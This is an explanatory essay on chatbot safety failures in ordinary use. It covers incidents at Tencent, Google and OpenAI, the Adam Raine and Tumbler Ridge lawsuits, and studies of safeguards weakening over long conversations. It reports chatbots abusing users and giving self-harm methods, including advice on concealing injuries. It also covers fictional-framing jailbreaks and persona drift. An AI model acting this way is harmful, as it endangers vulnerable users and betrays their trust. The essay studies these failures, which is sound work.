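# Safety failures of chatbots in ordinary use, without adversarial intent

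## How a chatbot is trained and what its safeguards are

A chatbot is a computer program that converses in everyday language. The best-known ones, such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, run on large language models, programs that have learned from enormous amounts of text how to continue any text they receive. Developers train these models further to be helpful and harmless, and add checks meant to catch harmful replies. Users and researchers have still reported safety failures in ordinary use, in which a chatbot encouraged self-harm, confirmed delusions, insulted people or took on a strange personality even though the user was not trying to make it break its developer's rules.

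In a mild case from China in early January 2026, a user asked Yuanbao, the chatbot of the internet company Tencent, to debug and change some code. The Star's *It's HAL out there* (2026) reports the user's account that the chatbot replied with abuse twice within two hours, including "Get lost". Tencent apologised and called the replies a "low-probability anomaly". According to Li (2026), in *Tencent apologizes for rude AI*, the company checked its logs and found that the user had done nothing to trigger the replies and that no employee had written them. TechNode's *Tencent probes abusive language incident involving Yuanbao AI assistant* (2026) reports that several people shared similar screenshots from coding sessions.

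It happened again in February, when a man in Xi'an asked Yuanbao for a Chinese New Year picture, requested several changes, and got an obscenity about his mother where the greeting should have been. This time Tencent blamed abnormal output in "multi-turn interactions", according to TechNode's *Tencent apologizes after AI tool Yuanbao uses offensive language toward user* (2026). The evidence for these incidents is thin, just users' screenshots and Tencent's account of its own logs, but both indicate that the abuse came from the model.

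Much worse things have happened in conversations with chatbots, but this case clearly raises the question of how a product meant to be helpful comes to abuse someone who only wanted help with code.

### From predicting text to playing an assistant

Training begins with pre-training, in which the model learns to predict the next word of a text. The developer collects a vast number of documents, such as books, news articles, code and forum threads, and feeds the model the opening of a passage. The developer then adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its output, so that its prediction moves closer to the word that comes next in the document. The finished model assigns a probability to every possible next word. To produce a text, the software draws one word according to those probabilities, appends it, and repeats, so some unlikely replies will turn up by chance. If one reply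 in a million were abusive, a service with tens of millions of daily users, each sending one message, would produce tens of abusive replies a day.

A model learns to represent characters as a by-product of this training. *The Persona Selection Model*, by Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) of Anthropic, the company that develops Claude, explains why. One of its examples is a story in which Linda asks David for a job reference while David secretly wants the same job. To continue it plausibly, a model needs some representation of what each of them wants and knows. To continue a quarrel on a web forum, it needs to represent the goals and manners of the people quarrelling. Marks and colleagues call these characters personas and compare the model to an author with a very large cast.

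Some of the people a model learns to imitate are unpleasant. A model trained on many programmers' discussions learns, among other things, how an irritated programmer answers a tedious request. An industry analyst cited by Li guessed that Yuanbao had picked up its abuse from programmers' notes in the training data, but Tencent did not give this cause in its apology.

A model that has only been pre-trained can already serve as a rough chatbot. The developer formats the input as a dialogue between a user and an "Assistant", and the model writes the Assistant's next lines. One early version began the input with fourteen sample conversations, all with a well-behaved Assistant, and relied on the model to continue the pattern.

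Post-training makes this improvised character the default. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the procedure at OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT. The company first trains the model on ideal replies written by people or existing models. It then uses reinforcement learning, in which the model writes replies to a prompt, reward signals score them, and an update makes high-scoring replies more likely and low-scoring ones less likely.

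People cannot score every reply that this process generates, so developers collect human ratings on a sample, typically judgements about which of two replies is better, and train a separate model to predict them. This preference model, which many papers call a reward model, then scores new replies. Developers usually combine it with other signals. OpenAI also considers whether an answer is correct, safe, consistent with the company's written rules and liked by users. Anthropic uses *Claude's Constitution*, a written description of the character it wants, in training. Outsiders know the general principle of such training better than the details, and RLHF Book's lecture notes *An Introduction to Character Training* (2026) describe the deliberate shaping of a model's character as largely unexplored in the public literature.

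Marks and colleagues argue that making some replies more likely and others less likely amounts to selecting a character, because each training example is evidence about what sort of person would answer that way, and training shifts the model towards that sort of person. They cite experiments in which a model trained to slip security holes into code also expressed a wish to harm people. When the training prompts openly asked for insecure code, this wider change did not appear, presumably because writing bad code on request is no sign of malice. This is decent evidence that models generalise by character, although Marks and colleagues say they are unsure how complete their account is. Post-training does not remove the other characters a model can play. In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) concluded from measurements inside three models that post-training ties a model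 only loosely to its assistant persona.

### What the model reads at each turn

A turn is one user message and the chatbot's reply to it. The model carries nothing over from one turn to the next. OpenAI's developer documentation describes each request as "independent and stateless", so the software has to resend the earlier messages and replies every time. All the text the model reads when it writes a reply is its context. This consists of the developer's instructions, the user's messages so far, any files or search results, and the model's own earlier replies.

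A conversation does not change the model's parameters. If a chatbot behaves differently at turn 200 than at turn 1, the same model is responding to a different text, unless the developer has swapped the model in the meantime.

The model wrote part of that text itself. Anthropic's *Protecting well being of users* observes that Claude treats earlier dialogue as its own and tends to stay consistent with it, even when a different model wrote the earlier replies, which makes a change of direction harder. The persona account predicts this. If the Assistant has been patient so far, it is likely to stay patient, and once it has been rude, further rudeness is more likely than it was at the start.

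The Yuanbao case may be an example of this. One user received two insults within two hours, which would almost never happen if they were independent accidents as rare as Tencent implied. If both insults came in the same conversation, the first was part of the input that produced the second, but press reports do not establish whether they did.

Context has a limit, which developers measure in tokens (words or pieces of words). Anthropic's *Context windows* gives the limit for its larger current models as a million tokens, enough for several novels, and reports that accuracy and recall decline as the context fills. When a conversation outgrows the limit, the software may drop the oldest messages or replace them with a summary. Something a user confided in the first hour may then be reduced to a line in that summary or lost entirely.

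### The layers of safeguards

Safeguards are all the measures meant to prevent harmful replies. A deployed chatbot has several layers of safeguards, which differ in how much of the user's history they process.

The safeguard closest to the reply is trained behaviour, the habits that post-training has put into the model itself. According to OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* (2025), the company has trained its models since early 2023 to withhold self-harm instructions and respond with support. Trained behaviour can draw on anything the user has said in the current conversation, but on nothing outside it unless the product adds notes from elsewhere to the context. Training makes some replies more likely and others less likely, but it does not strictly forbid any given sentence. OpenAI concedes in the same post that parts of this behaviour may degrade in long exchanges.

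The system prompt is a set of standing instructions that the software places before the user's first message. It too is text in the context, so it affects only that conversation. Developers can change it quickly. When an update in April 2025 made ChatGPT flatter its users, OpenAI changed the system prompt on a Sunday night to reduce the flattery. The return to the older model began on Monday and took about a day. Developers can also add to the prompt during a conversation. *Building safeguards for Claude* (2025) describes Anthropic doing this when an automatic check flags a possible attempt to produce spam or malware.

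Separate models called classifiers run these checks by sorting text into categories during the conversation. One of Anthropic's classifiers scans conversations for signs of suicidal thoughts and brings up a banner with helplines. OpenAI uses classifiers to block replies that go against the model's safety training, and has admitted that some replies were not blocked because a classifier rated them as less severe than they were. Developers choose how much text a classifier covers. It may check a single reply or, as in the checks Anthropic describes in *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5*, everything the model reads, including stored memory, files and search results. A classifier detects only the categories its developer chose, so one that looks for self-harm would not flag "Get lost".

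Routing sends a request to a different model. OpenAI's *Keeping Users Safe in the Age of AI* (2025) reports that in October 2025 a router was sending the parts of conversations that showed acute distress to models the company thought would handle them better, though this may have changed since. Anthropic uses routing to limit misuse. Its Opus 5 and Opus 5.5 models pass certain cybersecurity requests to a less capable model, and Opus 5.5 also passes on certain biology requests. The substitute model answers in the same conversation, so its input includes the previous model's replies.

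Human reviewers consider more context than any other safeguard. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) describes a process in which automated systems flag an account or a conversation, and trained staff then examine the exchange, the conversation around it and the user's behaviour over time. The process is mainly for identifying people who may be planning violence. Reviewers see a tiny fraction of all conversations and can usually act only after the chatbot has replied.

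These layers leave a gap for risk that builds up across separate conversations, each harmless by itself. OpenAI addressed part of this gap in May 2026 with safety summaries, which it explains in *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026). A model writes short factual notes on earlier signs of danger involving suicide, self-harm or harm to others. The system keeps these notes for a limited time and supplies them to later conversations where they are relevant. Anthropic also summarizes interactions, to detect misuse, such as hacking, across an account's activity. Neither scheme covers a false belief that grows over weeks of separate chats, unless it turns into talk of violence or suicide.

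Developers designed many of these safeguards with hostile users in mind. In May 2025, OpenAI said that the safety evaluations that could stop one of its releases dealt mostly with harm done by malicious users.

### Three candidate explanations

Four terms recur in arguments about why these safeguards fail. A jailbreak is an input meant to get past a model's safeguards. For example, a user who wants forbidden instructions might tell the model to play a villain who answers everything.

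An adversarial input differs only slightly from a harmless one but makes the model fail, and a deliberate search can find it. For example, someone might try thousands of small changes to the wording and punctuation of a refused request until the model answers one version.

Distribution shift is a difference between the inputs a model was trained on and those it receives in use. OpenAI said, for example, that people had begun to ask ChatGPT for deeply personal advice, which the company had seen much less of a year earlier.

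A training artifact is unwanted behaviour that the training signal taught or rewarded. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes a harmless case in which a reward meant to encourage a playful style also favoured replies that mentioned goblins, and the models began to mention them everywhere.

The first of the three candidate explanations is adversarial fragility, which means that the safeguards fail on some adversarial inputs. On this view, a chatbot has many weak spots that an attacker could find by searching, and an ordinary user sometimes triggers one by accident. The man in Xi'an would have done so with the sequence of requests he typed while revising his New Year picture.

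If distribution shift is the cause, failures are less a matter of chance. Post-training covered some kinds of conversation well but hardly covered others, such as very long or intimate conversations and ones that return to the same subject day after day. The trained behaviour then fails to carry over to these, so all conversations of these kinds are at risk.

The remaining possibility is that the chatbot is doing what training taught it. ChatGPT's habit of mentioning goblins shows how hard this can be to recognise from outside. The reward applied only to an optional "Nerdy" personality, which accounted for 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of their goblin mentions. As the habit grew under that personality during training, it grew at nearly the same relative rate in replies without it. OpenAI found that replies written by the model had been included in later training data, which is one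 way such a habit can spread. If the habit were agreement or flattery instead, the same process could produce something harmful.

The explanations can overlap, since a habit that training rewarded in one setting may do damage only in another that the developer never tested. But they call for different repairs. A developer would search for scattered weak spots and patch them, address a shift by training on the missing kinds of conversation, and have to change the reward to remove an artifact.

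## What counts as a failure in ordinary use

Which of these explanations fits depends partly on which conversations count as ordinary. The programmers who got abuse from Yuanbao clearly qualify, because they wanted help with code and asked for it. It is harder to classify a suicidal teenager who tells a chatbot that his question concerns a fictional character. OpenAI and the parents of Adam Raine, who died in April 2025, are in court partly over how to classify his use of its chatbot.

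### Three questions about a conversation

People who call a chatbot conversation adversarial tend to treat three separate questions as one. Did the user want output that the developer forbids? Did someone find the input by trying different versions on the model and keeping what worked? Could the developer have foreseen this kind of conversation?

A typical attacker, such as someone who spends an evening rephrasing a request until a chatbot writes malware, wants the harmful output, searches for a way to get it, and may end up with a prompt so odd that no developer would have thought of it. These three features don't always occur together. A tester whom the developer pays to attack its own model searches just as hard but has no use for the malware. A person who simply types "write me some malware" wants it but hasn't searched for a way to get it, and the request is unlikely to have surprised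 the developer.

A user's wanting something forbidden does not by itself make the use adversarial. A customer who asks a pharmacist for a restricted drug without a prescription is making the kind of request the prescription rule exists for, and a pharmacist who hands over the drug has failed. Forging a prescription would be adversarial, because it is an attempt to get around the rule. Chatbot safeguards are likewise meant to handle plain requests for forbidden things routinely, so a chatbot that grants one has failed in ordinary use.

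Whether the user searched for a way past the safeguards is a better test, but it misses some cases. Many people copy a jailbreak that someone else found from a web forum, and a lie can work on the first attempt. In these cases, as in a search, the input is meant to get past the safeguards, and a definition can be based on that purpose. A failure in ordinary use is a harmful reply, or a reply that fails to address clear signs of danger, that did not depend on any input written to get past the safeguards.

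The definition refers to harmful replies rather than forbidden ones because developers write their own rules and can loosen them. It ignores the terms of service because a user can break them without trying to get past any safeguards, for example by being too young. It also leaves out foreseeability, which matters a great deal when deciding whether to blame the developer, because a harmful reply to an innocent question is a failure whether or not anyone could have predicted it.

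### Hard cases

In March 2016 Microsoft released Tay, a Twitter chatbot for 18- to 24-year-olds that learned from the people who talked to it. It soon posted racist messages and denied the Holocaust, and Microsoft switched it off within 24 hours. According to BBC's *Tay*, the company blamed a "coordinated attack by a subset of people". Tay's failure falls outside the definition because those people worked together to get the offensive posts, though Microsoft might have foreseen this when it let strangers on the internet teach its chatbot.

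Tay is a hard case because it learned from its conversations, so an attack by some users could change what it wrote to others who were using it in an ordinary way. For this reason, the definition excludes inputs written to get past the safeguards, whoever wrote them. Current chatbots do not learn from their users in this way, but web pages and files can still bring a stranger's text into a chatbot's context.

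In November 2024, CBS News reported that Gemini, Google's chatbot, had told Vidhay Reddy, a graduate student in Michigan, that he was a burden on society and asked him to die. Reddy was using it for homework about the problems of ageing adults. Google called the reply nonsensical, conceded that it broke the company's policies and said it had acted to prevent similar ones. Reddy was not seeking forbidden content or trying to make the chatbot fail, so this is as clear a failure in ordinary use as Yuanbao's. The case also shows that a company can foresee a conversation without foreseeing how it will fail. Google certainly knew that students would paste in homework, but it could not have known that this student's homework would end in abuse.

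A reader of The Atlantic heard the name Molech in a television programme and, out of curiosity, asked ChatGPT about it. (Molech is a god whom the Bible connects with child sacrifice and whom later tradition turned into a demon.) The chatbot went on to produce a ritual offering, and the alarmed reader contacted the magazine. In July 2025, Lila Shroff reported in The Atlantic that she and two fellow journalists had got similar results in separate conversations, including ritual instructions that involved self-injury. When she asked ChatGPT directly how to injure herself, it referred her to a crisis line.

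The reader clearly falls within the definition. The journalists, much like the paid tester, knew what they were looking for and asked for it, but they needed very little searching because they were repeating what someone had already done out of curiosity. Their test is therefore decent evidence that an ordinary conversation can end this way, though it doesn't show how often this happens. Judging by the crisis line, the story about an ancient god had the effect of a disguise, although the reader had not intended one.

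The user in the Tumbler Ridge case, in British Columbia, had very bad intentions. On 10 February 2026 Jesse Van Rootselaar, who was 18, killed her mother and half-brother at home and six people at a school, and then herself. Eight months earlier OpenAI's automated systems had flagged her ChatGPT account for "gun violence activity and planning", according to a lawsuit quoted in NPR's *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety* (2026). OpenAI closed the account without telling the police. Infobae's *Una jueza de California rechazó ocultar las conversaciones de ChatGPT* (2026) reports that OpenAI has since said the material did not reach its threshold of an imminent and credible risk. She opened a second account, which the company says it discovered only after the shooting.

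Little of what she and ChatGPT wrote to each other was public by early December 2026. On 3 December Jacqueline Scott Corley, the federal judge in California hearing the suits, ordered most of it into the public record. The judge allowed OpenAI to hide only one name and any practical guidance on making explosives or other weapons, so the file presumably contains such guidance, though ChatGPT did not necessarily write it. Press accounts mention no jailbreak, and the conversations were probably fairly open if a system could detect "planning" in them.

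If she did ask plainly, her use was ordinary in the sense defined above, even though "ordinary" suggests "innocent". There would be little need for safeguards if all users were innocent, and a plain request from someone planning violence is close to the easiest test of them. A developer that called such a request adversarial would be exempting its product from the main thing the safeguards are for.

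The suits are at least as much about OpenAI's conduct after its systems had raised the alarm. Seven families sued in April 2026, alleging negligence and a defective product (Michigan Public, 2026), and thirty more complaints followed in September. The later plaintiffs allege that OpenAI's investigators recommended alerting the police and that the public relations team overruled them. Jason Kwon, the company's chief strategy officer, called the claims about its internal decision false. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, has apologised for the failure to alert the police. *OpenAI Says It's Not A Therapist In Canadian Shooting Suits* (Field, 2026) reports that the company argued in November that it does not share a psychotherapist's duty to warn the authorities of a patient's credible threats. Human review is one of the safeguards, so a wrong decision by reviewers is also a failure. In this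 case, the automatic detection seems to have worked.

### The case of Adam Raine

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, began using ChatGPT for schoolwork in September 2024. He died by suicide on 11 April 2025. His parents, Matthew and Maria Raine, sued OpenAI and Altman that August (Los Angeles Times, 2025). They later expanded their account in a *First Amended Complaint*, which quotes at length from conversations they found on his devices. Their account is an allegation, and their lawyers chose the quotations.

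According to the Raines, Adam's questions moved within a few months from geometry and chemistry to his own state of mind. In December 2024 he told ChatGPT that he found the thought of suicide calming, and it responded sympathetically and said that many anxious people feel this way. From January it discussed methods with him. In March and April he told it about four attempts and sent photographs of injuries. ChatGPT often suggested that he seek help, but then continued the conversation.

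Some of the replies the Raines quote are much worse than a failure to act. After one attempt, ChatGPT suggested how Adam could hide a mark from his family. When he wrote that he wanted to leave something in his room so someone would find it and stop him, ChatGPT asked him not to and suggested he confide in the chatbot first. It offered to help him write a letter to his parents. In the hours before he died, it answered technical questions about his preparations.

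The Raines also state that OpenAI's monitoring flagged 377 of Adam's messages for self-harm, 23 of them with more than 90% confidence, and that the flags rose from two or three a week in December to more than twenty a week in April. They count 213 mentions of suicide by Adam and 1,275 by ChatGPT. These counts are weaker evidence than the flags, because a chatbot adds to its own count when it urges someone not to kill himself or names a suicide hotline. If the figures for the flags are right, a classifier repeatedly detected the danger and the conversations continued.

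The most disputed exchange took place in March 2025, when Adam asked ChatGPT a general question about methods and it answered. According to the complaint, ChatGPT then offered to help if he was asking "from a writing or world-building angle", although he had not mentioned fiction, and said it was there for that too if he had personal reasons. When he asked something more specific, it held back at first and gave him crisis resources, but it answered after he wrote that he was building a character. The Raines argue that ChatGPT had taught him how to get around its safeguards. They say he made his first attempt in the early hours of 22 March, using what it had told him.

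The Raines also blame OpenAI's rules. By their account, ChatGPT at first refused outright to discuss self-harm. In May 2024, days before the release of GPT-4o, the model Adam used, OpenAI told it to give users who raised the subject room to feel heard and not to leave the conversation. In February 2025 the company took suicide and self-harm off its list of disallowed content and asked for "extra care in risky situations". The Raines point out that Adam's use then rose from a few dozen chats a day in January to more than 300 in April, but his crisis was deepening over the same weeks and could explain the rise just as well.

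OpenAI disputes this history, maintaining that its training since early 2023 also called for supportive replies, not only refusals. Even under the May 2024 rules, as the Raines quote them, ChatGPT was not to "encourage or enable self-harm". Replies like the ones in the complaint would have broken that rule. The loosened rules may have led ChatGPT to continue conversations it would once have ended, but they do not explain why it gave instructions.

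OpenAI responded to the suit in November 2025, denying that ChatGPT had caused Adam's death. It attributed the harm to his "misuse, unauthorized use, unintended use, unforeseeable use, and/or improper use", as Hindustan Times' *From murders to suicides* quotes from NBC News. According to Thubron's *OpenAI blames teen's suicide on his "misuse" of ChatGPT*, the company argued that Adam had broken its terms of service, which forbid users to ask for advice about suicide or self-harm. OpenAI also objected that the Raines quote selectively, and it filed fuller logs, which are under seal. The company wrote that these logs show Adam telling ChatGPT that his suicidal thoughts began at 11, that people he trusted had ignored his cries for help and that an increased dose of medication had made him worse.

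Eliza Orlins, a public defender whose newsletter is openly hostile to OpenAI, reports more of the same response in *ChatGPT Mentioned Suicide to a Teenager 1,275 Times*. According to her, OpenAI noted that ChatGPT had directed Adam to crisis resources more than 100 times and that he was using it without parental consent. It also argued that he had bypassed ChatGPT's safety measures by claiming to be building a character.

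The two sides agree on some of this. The Raines quote Adam as telling ChatGPT that he had been suicidal since about 11, and they describe him trying to get his mother to notice an injury. The two sides mostly disagree about what caused his death and who is responsible for how he used ChatGPT. OpenAI's defence is awkward on the question of responsibility, because it forbade users to ask about suicide, which shows it foresaw that they would, and it had trained its model for years to respond when they did. Jay Edelson, who represents the Raines and also the families in Tumbler Ridge, complained that OpenAI was blaming Adam for using ChatGPT "in the very way it was programmed to act".

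No jury has weighed these arguments, as far as press reports up to early December 2026 show. On 3 February, Judge Stephen Murphy grouped the Raine case with eleven other suits against OpenAI and halted all twelve until a trial judge took over (Superior Court of California, *Order Re: Petition for Coordination*, 2026). OpenAI and seven other plaintiffs had wanted the cases grouped, but the Raines had opposed it. By December the group had grown to 33, according to The San Francisco Focal's *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026). KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight* treated it as still an open question whether the law can hold OpenAI responsible.

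### When a person in distress finds the words that work

OpenAI is right that Adam's claim to be building a character was, taken by itself, a jailbreak. By his parents' own account the claim was untrue, and he seems to have made it to get the chatbot to answer.

Most of what the Raines describe, however, does not depend on the character exchange. Adam told ChatGPT openly that he was suicidal, that he had made attempts and, near the end, what he was preparing. ChatGPT's advice on hiding an injury and its offer to help with a letter did not follow directly from the exchange about the character, so both are failures in ordinary use, if the quotations are accurate.

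The exchange itself is harder to classify. An attacker who studies refusals may try hundreds of wordings, but Adam tried one, which the Raines say the chatbot had supplied. His purpose was probably also less settled than an attacker's. He wanted instructions, but he also wanted his family to find out and stop him, so part of him would have been glad if the safeguards had worked.

OpenAI could fairly reply that novelists write about suicide, and that a chatbot would be of no use to them if it treated every mention of a character as a lie. This is a good argument when a user opens a new conversation with a question about a novel, since the model has nothing else to go on. It is a poor one when the user has already described his own attempts, as Adam had. An attentive person who had read his earlier messages would not have believed him.

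That suggests how to read "without adversarial intent" for people in distress, whose intentions are hard to establish afterwards. A disguise should count as an attack only if it could have fooled an attentive reader of the same context. Otherwise the safeguards failed despite having enough information. Adam's case therefore depends largely on what was in the context when he wrote about his character. The Raines allege that ChatGPT had the full history of his suicidal thoughts, but the lines they quote do not establish how much of it the software supplied in that exchange. The sealed logs may show this.

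### Four kinds of failure

The failures fall into four kinds, according to what goes wrong in the replies. Some kinds take more text to detect than others, which matters because some classifiers check only a single reply.

Harmful content is information or encouragement that the chatbot should not give to anyone in the user's position, such as the ritual instructions in The Atlantic's report or the answers about methods that the Raines allege. It is usually the easiest kind of failure to detect, because a reader can often recognize it from the reply alone. Many jailbreaks also aim to produce such content, so developers have had strong reasons to guard against it.

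A chatbot misses signs of danger when its reply might be acceptable elsewhere but ignores something the user has revealed. IBTimes UK's *Woman, 31, Tragically Passes After ChatGPT Allegedly Assures Her* describes a lawsuit alleging such a failure, brought by the parents of Bowen Wan, a 31-year-old software engineer in Seattle. She had asked ChatGPT about reducing her epilepsy medicine. It first recommended medical supervision, then allegedly drew up a schedule for stopping altogether. As she reported confusion, lost time and finally a seizure, it allegedly attributed her symptoms to her brain adjusting and encouraged her to continue. She died in February 2026. The medical examiner ruled the cause sudden unexpected death in epilepsy, which does not establish that the chatbot was responsible. OpenAI responded that ChatGPT should not replace professional care and that its newer models are better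 at recognising emergencies.

The family of a man killed in the 2025 shooting at Florida State University makes a similar complaint, alleging that ChatGPT "either defectively failed to connect the dots" in the accused gunman's conversations or was never properly designed to recognise the threat. A classifier that checks one reply at a time will miss many failures of this kind because it doesn't see the user's earlier messages.

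A chatbot's character is unstable when it departs from the helpful assistant that the developer intended. Examples include Gemini's message to Reddy, Yuanbao's insults, and Microsoft's Bing chatbot declaring its love for a journalist in 2023. Some replies, like Gemini's, are obviously wrong on their own, but others look strange only when compared with how the same chatbot normally talks or what it wrote an hour earlier.

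Confirmation of false beliefs occurs when a chatbot agrees with a user's false belief to the point where the belief does harm, as the plaintiffs in several lawsuits over delusions allege. Each reply may be polite and contain nothing that a filter for dangerous content would catch. To recognise the failure, a reader has to know that the belief is false and often has to follow the conversation over many turns.

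Eight American states that sued OpenAI in October 2026 allege three of the four kinds of failure. Bernard and Hendrix (2026), in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, list the harms the states allege, including assistance with violence and suicide, failure to discourage either, dangerous medical advice, and encouragement of paranoia and delusions. Their list does not include the fourth kind, an unstable character, perhaps because a chatbot's insult seldom leads to an injury that a court can compensate. One conversation can also contain several kinds of failure. The Raines allege both harmful content and missed signs of danger, sometimes in the same reply.

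## Safeguards that weaken as a conversation grows longer

Adam Raine's conversations with ChatGPT went on for months. His parents sued OpenAI in August 2025, and on the 26th of that month the company acknowledged that its safeguards work more reliably in short exchanges than in long ones, and that as a conversation grows "parts of the model's safety training may degrade". For example, it said, ChatGPT may correctly point to a hotline when someone first mentions suicidal intent, but after many messages over a long period it might eventually give an answer that goes against its safeguards.

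OpenAI had no reason to exaggerate this, and it can examine far more real conversations than any outsider, so the admission carries some weight. But in its post, the company gave no figures on this point and did not say how long a conversation has to be, how much worse the replies become or how it found out. Microsoft limited the length of sessions with its Bing chatbot in 2023 because of a similar worry. The word "degrade" is also slightly misleading, because a conversation does not change the model's parameters, so its training stays the same.

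### Failures per turn

Long conversations would go wrong more often even if nothing weakened, simply because they contain more replies. Let h be the chance that a turn produces a failure when none of the earlier turns has. If h is the same at every turn, the chance of getting through n turns without a failure is (1 − h)^n, and the chance of at least one failure is

1 − (1 − h)^n.

If the chance of a failure on each turn, h, is 0.1%, a conversation of ten turns has about a 1% chance of at least one failure, and one of 200 turns has about an 18% chance. The risk grows with the number of turns even though the chatbot is as safe at turn 200 as it was at turn 1.

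Suppose instead that h, the chance of a failure at each turn, rises steadily from 0.1% at the first turn to 0.5% at the 200th. Multiplying the chances of getting through each turn without a failure gives about a 45% chance of at least one failure, compared with 18% if h stays at 0.1%. Degradation, meaning the rise in h, accounts only for the increase from 18% to 45%.

OpenAI's hotline example fits either case, since a chatbot with a small constant h will also sometimes answer well at turn 5 and badly at turn 150. Counting how many long conversations went wrong is therefore not enough to establish degradation. A researcher has to estimate h at different depths while keeping the requests the same. A person in a crisis may begin with a general complaint and work up to much harder questions, and h then rises because the messages have become harder to answer safely. The cleanest experiment puts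 the same request at several points in a conversation and compares the replies.

### Tests at different lengths

Apart from OpenAI's statements, the evidence on length discussed here comes from simulated conversations, many of them short. *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response* (2026), a study of an automated test for suicide risk, limited conversations to 20 turns or 4,000 words to standardize the time clinicians needed to rate them. A test that short may well show whether a chatbot recognises a warning sign, but it will miss a decline that begins at turn 150.

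An early study measured how well chatbots keep following instructions, rather than how safe they are. In *Measuring and Controlling Instruction (In)Stability in Language Model Dialogs*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2024) had two copies of the same chatbot talk to each other, each with its own system prompt, such as an instruction to always reply in French or to be very happy. For each round, the researchers replaced the simulated user's message with a test question, and a short program checked whether the answer still obeyed the system prompt. On average across 200 conversations, Meta's Llama 2 obeyed its prompt less and less over eight rounds. It also began to follow the other chatbot's prompt, which it could not see, presumably because it was reading so much text written in that manner. Li and colleagues called the loss of obedience instruction drift and also reported it in OpenAI's GPT-3.5.

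Both models are long out of date, but newer ones still drift. Leins, Haase and colleagues (2026), in *Prompting Against Persona Drift*, told four models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5, to play a student with ADHD who tells a friend about the school day. At regular intervals, the models also rated how strongly the student's recent messages showed symptoms of ADHD, from 0 to 54. In the 200 conversations without any intervention, the average score fell from 27.5 to 7.6 within 14 replies, even though the friend was not trying to talk the student out of the role.

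Leins and colleagues then tried to slow the decline by adding text to the context in 1,000 further conversations. A two-sentence reminder of the role slowed it by 22–27%, and repeating the whole description of the student slowed it by 35–38%. The most effective method, which slowed it by 87%, used a separate model to compare the student's latest behaviour with the behaviour at the start and write a specific correction. None of the methods stopped the decline. The fixed reminders also had only a brief effect. Scores barely moved across intervals with a reminder and fell by about five points across intervals without one, although the second figure includes the early decline before any reminder. A developer that repeated its safety rules during a long chat might see a similar effect, and the reminder might help more if it specified what had gone wrong. This is only a guess, because playing a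 student with ADHD is very different from refusing to help someone hurt themselves.

Drift from an assigned role can even make a chatbot safer. Luz de Araujo, Hedderich and colleagues (2025), in *Persistent Personas?*, gave seven models the roles of eight fictional characters, including a vampire and the murderous computer HAL 9000. They generated conversations of more than 100 turns. Some were interviews with the character, and others consisted of ordinary requests that real people had sent to chatbots, such as one for a shortbread recipe. They cut each conversation off at ten points, from start to end, and asked the same 450 test questions at each point. Some questions were unsafe, such as how to kill a neighbour, and others only sounded unsafe, such as how to kill a Python script (stop a running program).

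Models playing characters were at first less safe than the same models without a role. As the conversations grew longer, the roles faded and the models went back towards their default behaviour, refusing more of the unsafe questions. One model playing a vampire answered in character when asked about causing pain at the start, but flatly refused the same question after 102 turns.

This is close to the clean experiment described above, and the result counts against the claim that length always weakens safeguards. It does fit with instruction drift, because in both studies the text at the beginning had less influence as the conversation went on. Drift weakens safety rules written in the system prompt, but it helps when the system prompt assigns a villain and the safety comes from post-training. The study's main weakness as evidence about people in distress is that its questions were blunt and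 unrelated to the preceding conversations, whereas a person in a crisis returns to the dangerous subject repeatedly. Part of the gain may also have been indiscriminate caution, since in the interviews the models became more likely to refuse harmless questions too.

*When Refusals Fail* (Hadeliya, Jauhar and colleagues, 2025) came closer to testing length by itself. The study tested agents, which are models that can use tools to carry out a task, and padded harmful requests with up to 200,000 tokens of filler, ranging from random tokens to fiction and Wikipedia articles. With random filler, the refusal rate of the small model GPT-4.1-nano rose from about 5% to nearly 40%, while GPT-5 kept refusing most requests at every length tested. The refusal rate of xAI's Grok 4 Fast fell from about 80% to about 10% according to the abstract, but only to about half its starting level according to the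 results section.

Most of the agents also got worse at harmless tasks, much as chatbots do when a user's instructions arrive over several turns. At 200,000 tokens Grok 4 Fast completed none of the harmless tasks, so it would have been little help with harmful ones either. Hadeliya and colleagues suspect that something other than safety training triggered some of the extra refusals. Length alone evidently affects different models in different directions, so it is a poor general explanation for what OpenAI described.

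### Users who keep pushing

The fall in safety is more consistent when the simulated user applies pressure. Cheng, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *The Slow Drift of Support*, created 50 virtual patients and had each talk to three models (DeepSeek-Chat, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Grok 3) for up to 20 turns. A reply counted as a breach if the model did something a responsible supporter would not do, such as approving of self-harm, posing as a doctor or presenting itself as the patient's only support. The most common breach was a promise of certainty, such as "You will definitely be fine".

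In one version, the patient followed a fixed script that moved gradually from everyday worries to the sensitive point, and the first breach came at turn 9.21 on average. In the other, a planning model checked each reply for weaknesses and directed the patient's next message toward them, and the first breach came at turn 4.64 on average. The first version is fairly close to ordinary use, because an anxious person who repeatedly asks for reassurance is not trying to get past the safeguards. The second is adversarial because it searches for weaknesses.

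Neither average shows that the models degraded. If the chance of a breach stayed constant at about 4% per turn, the average first breach would also fall near turn nine among 20-turn conversations that contain one. Even if that chance did rise, the script was designed to become more demanding in later turns. The study does show that anxious requests for comfort can draw out bad replies well before turn 20, and that the user's behavior strongly affects how soon they appear.

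Salmani and Lewis (2026), in *Evaluating Language Model Safety Across Long Adversarial Conversations*, ran much longer tests on three open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. Each conversation began with a harmful request for either specialised medical advice or information about building weapons. A second copy of the same model then played the user, with instructions to keep pursuing the harmful goal. The researchers followed the conversations through 51 chatbot replies (a depth of 101, counting every message), and a classifier labelled each reply safe or unsafe. Depending on the model and the request, it labelled 85–100% of first replies safe, compared with 38–61% of sixth replies and 15–44% of 51st replies.

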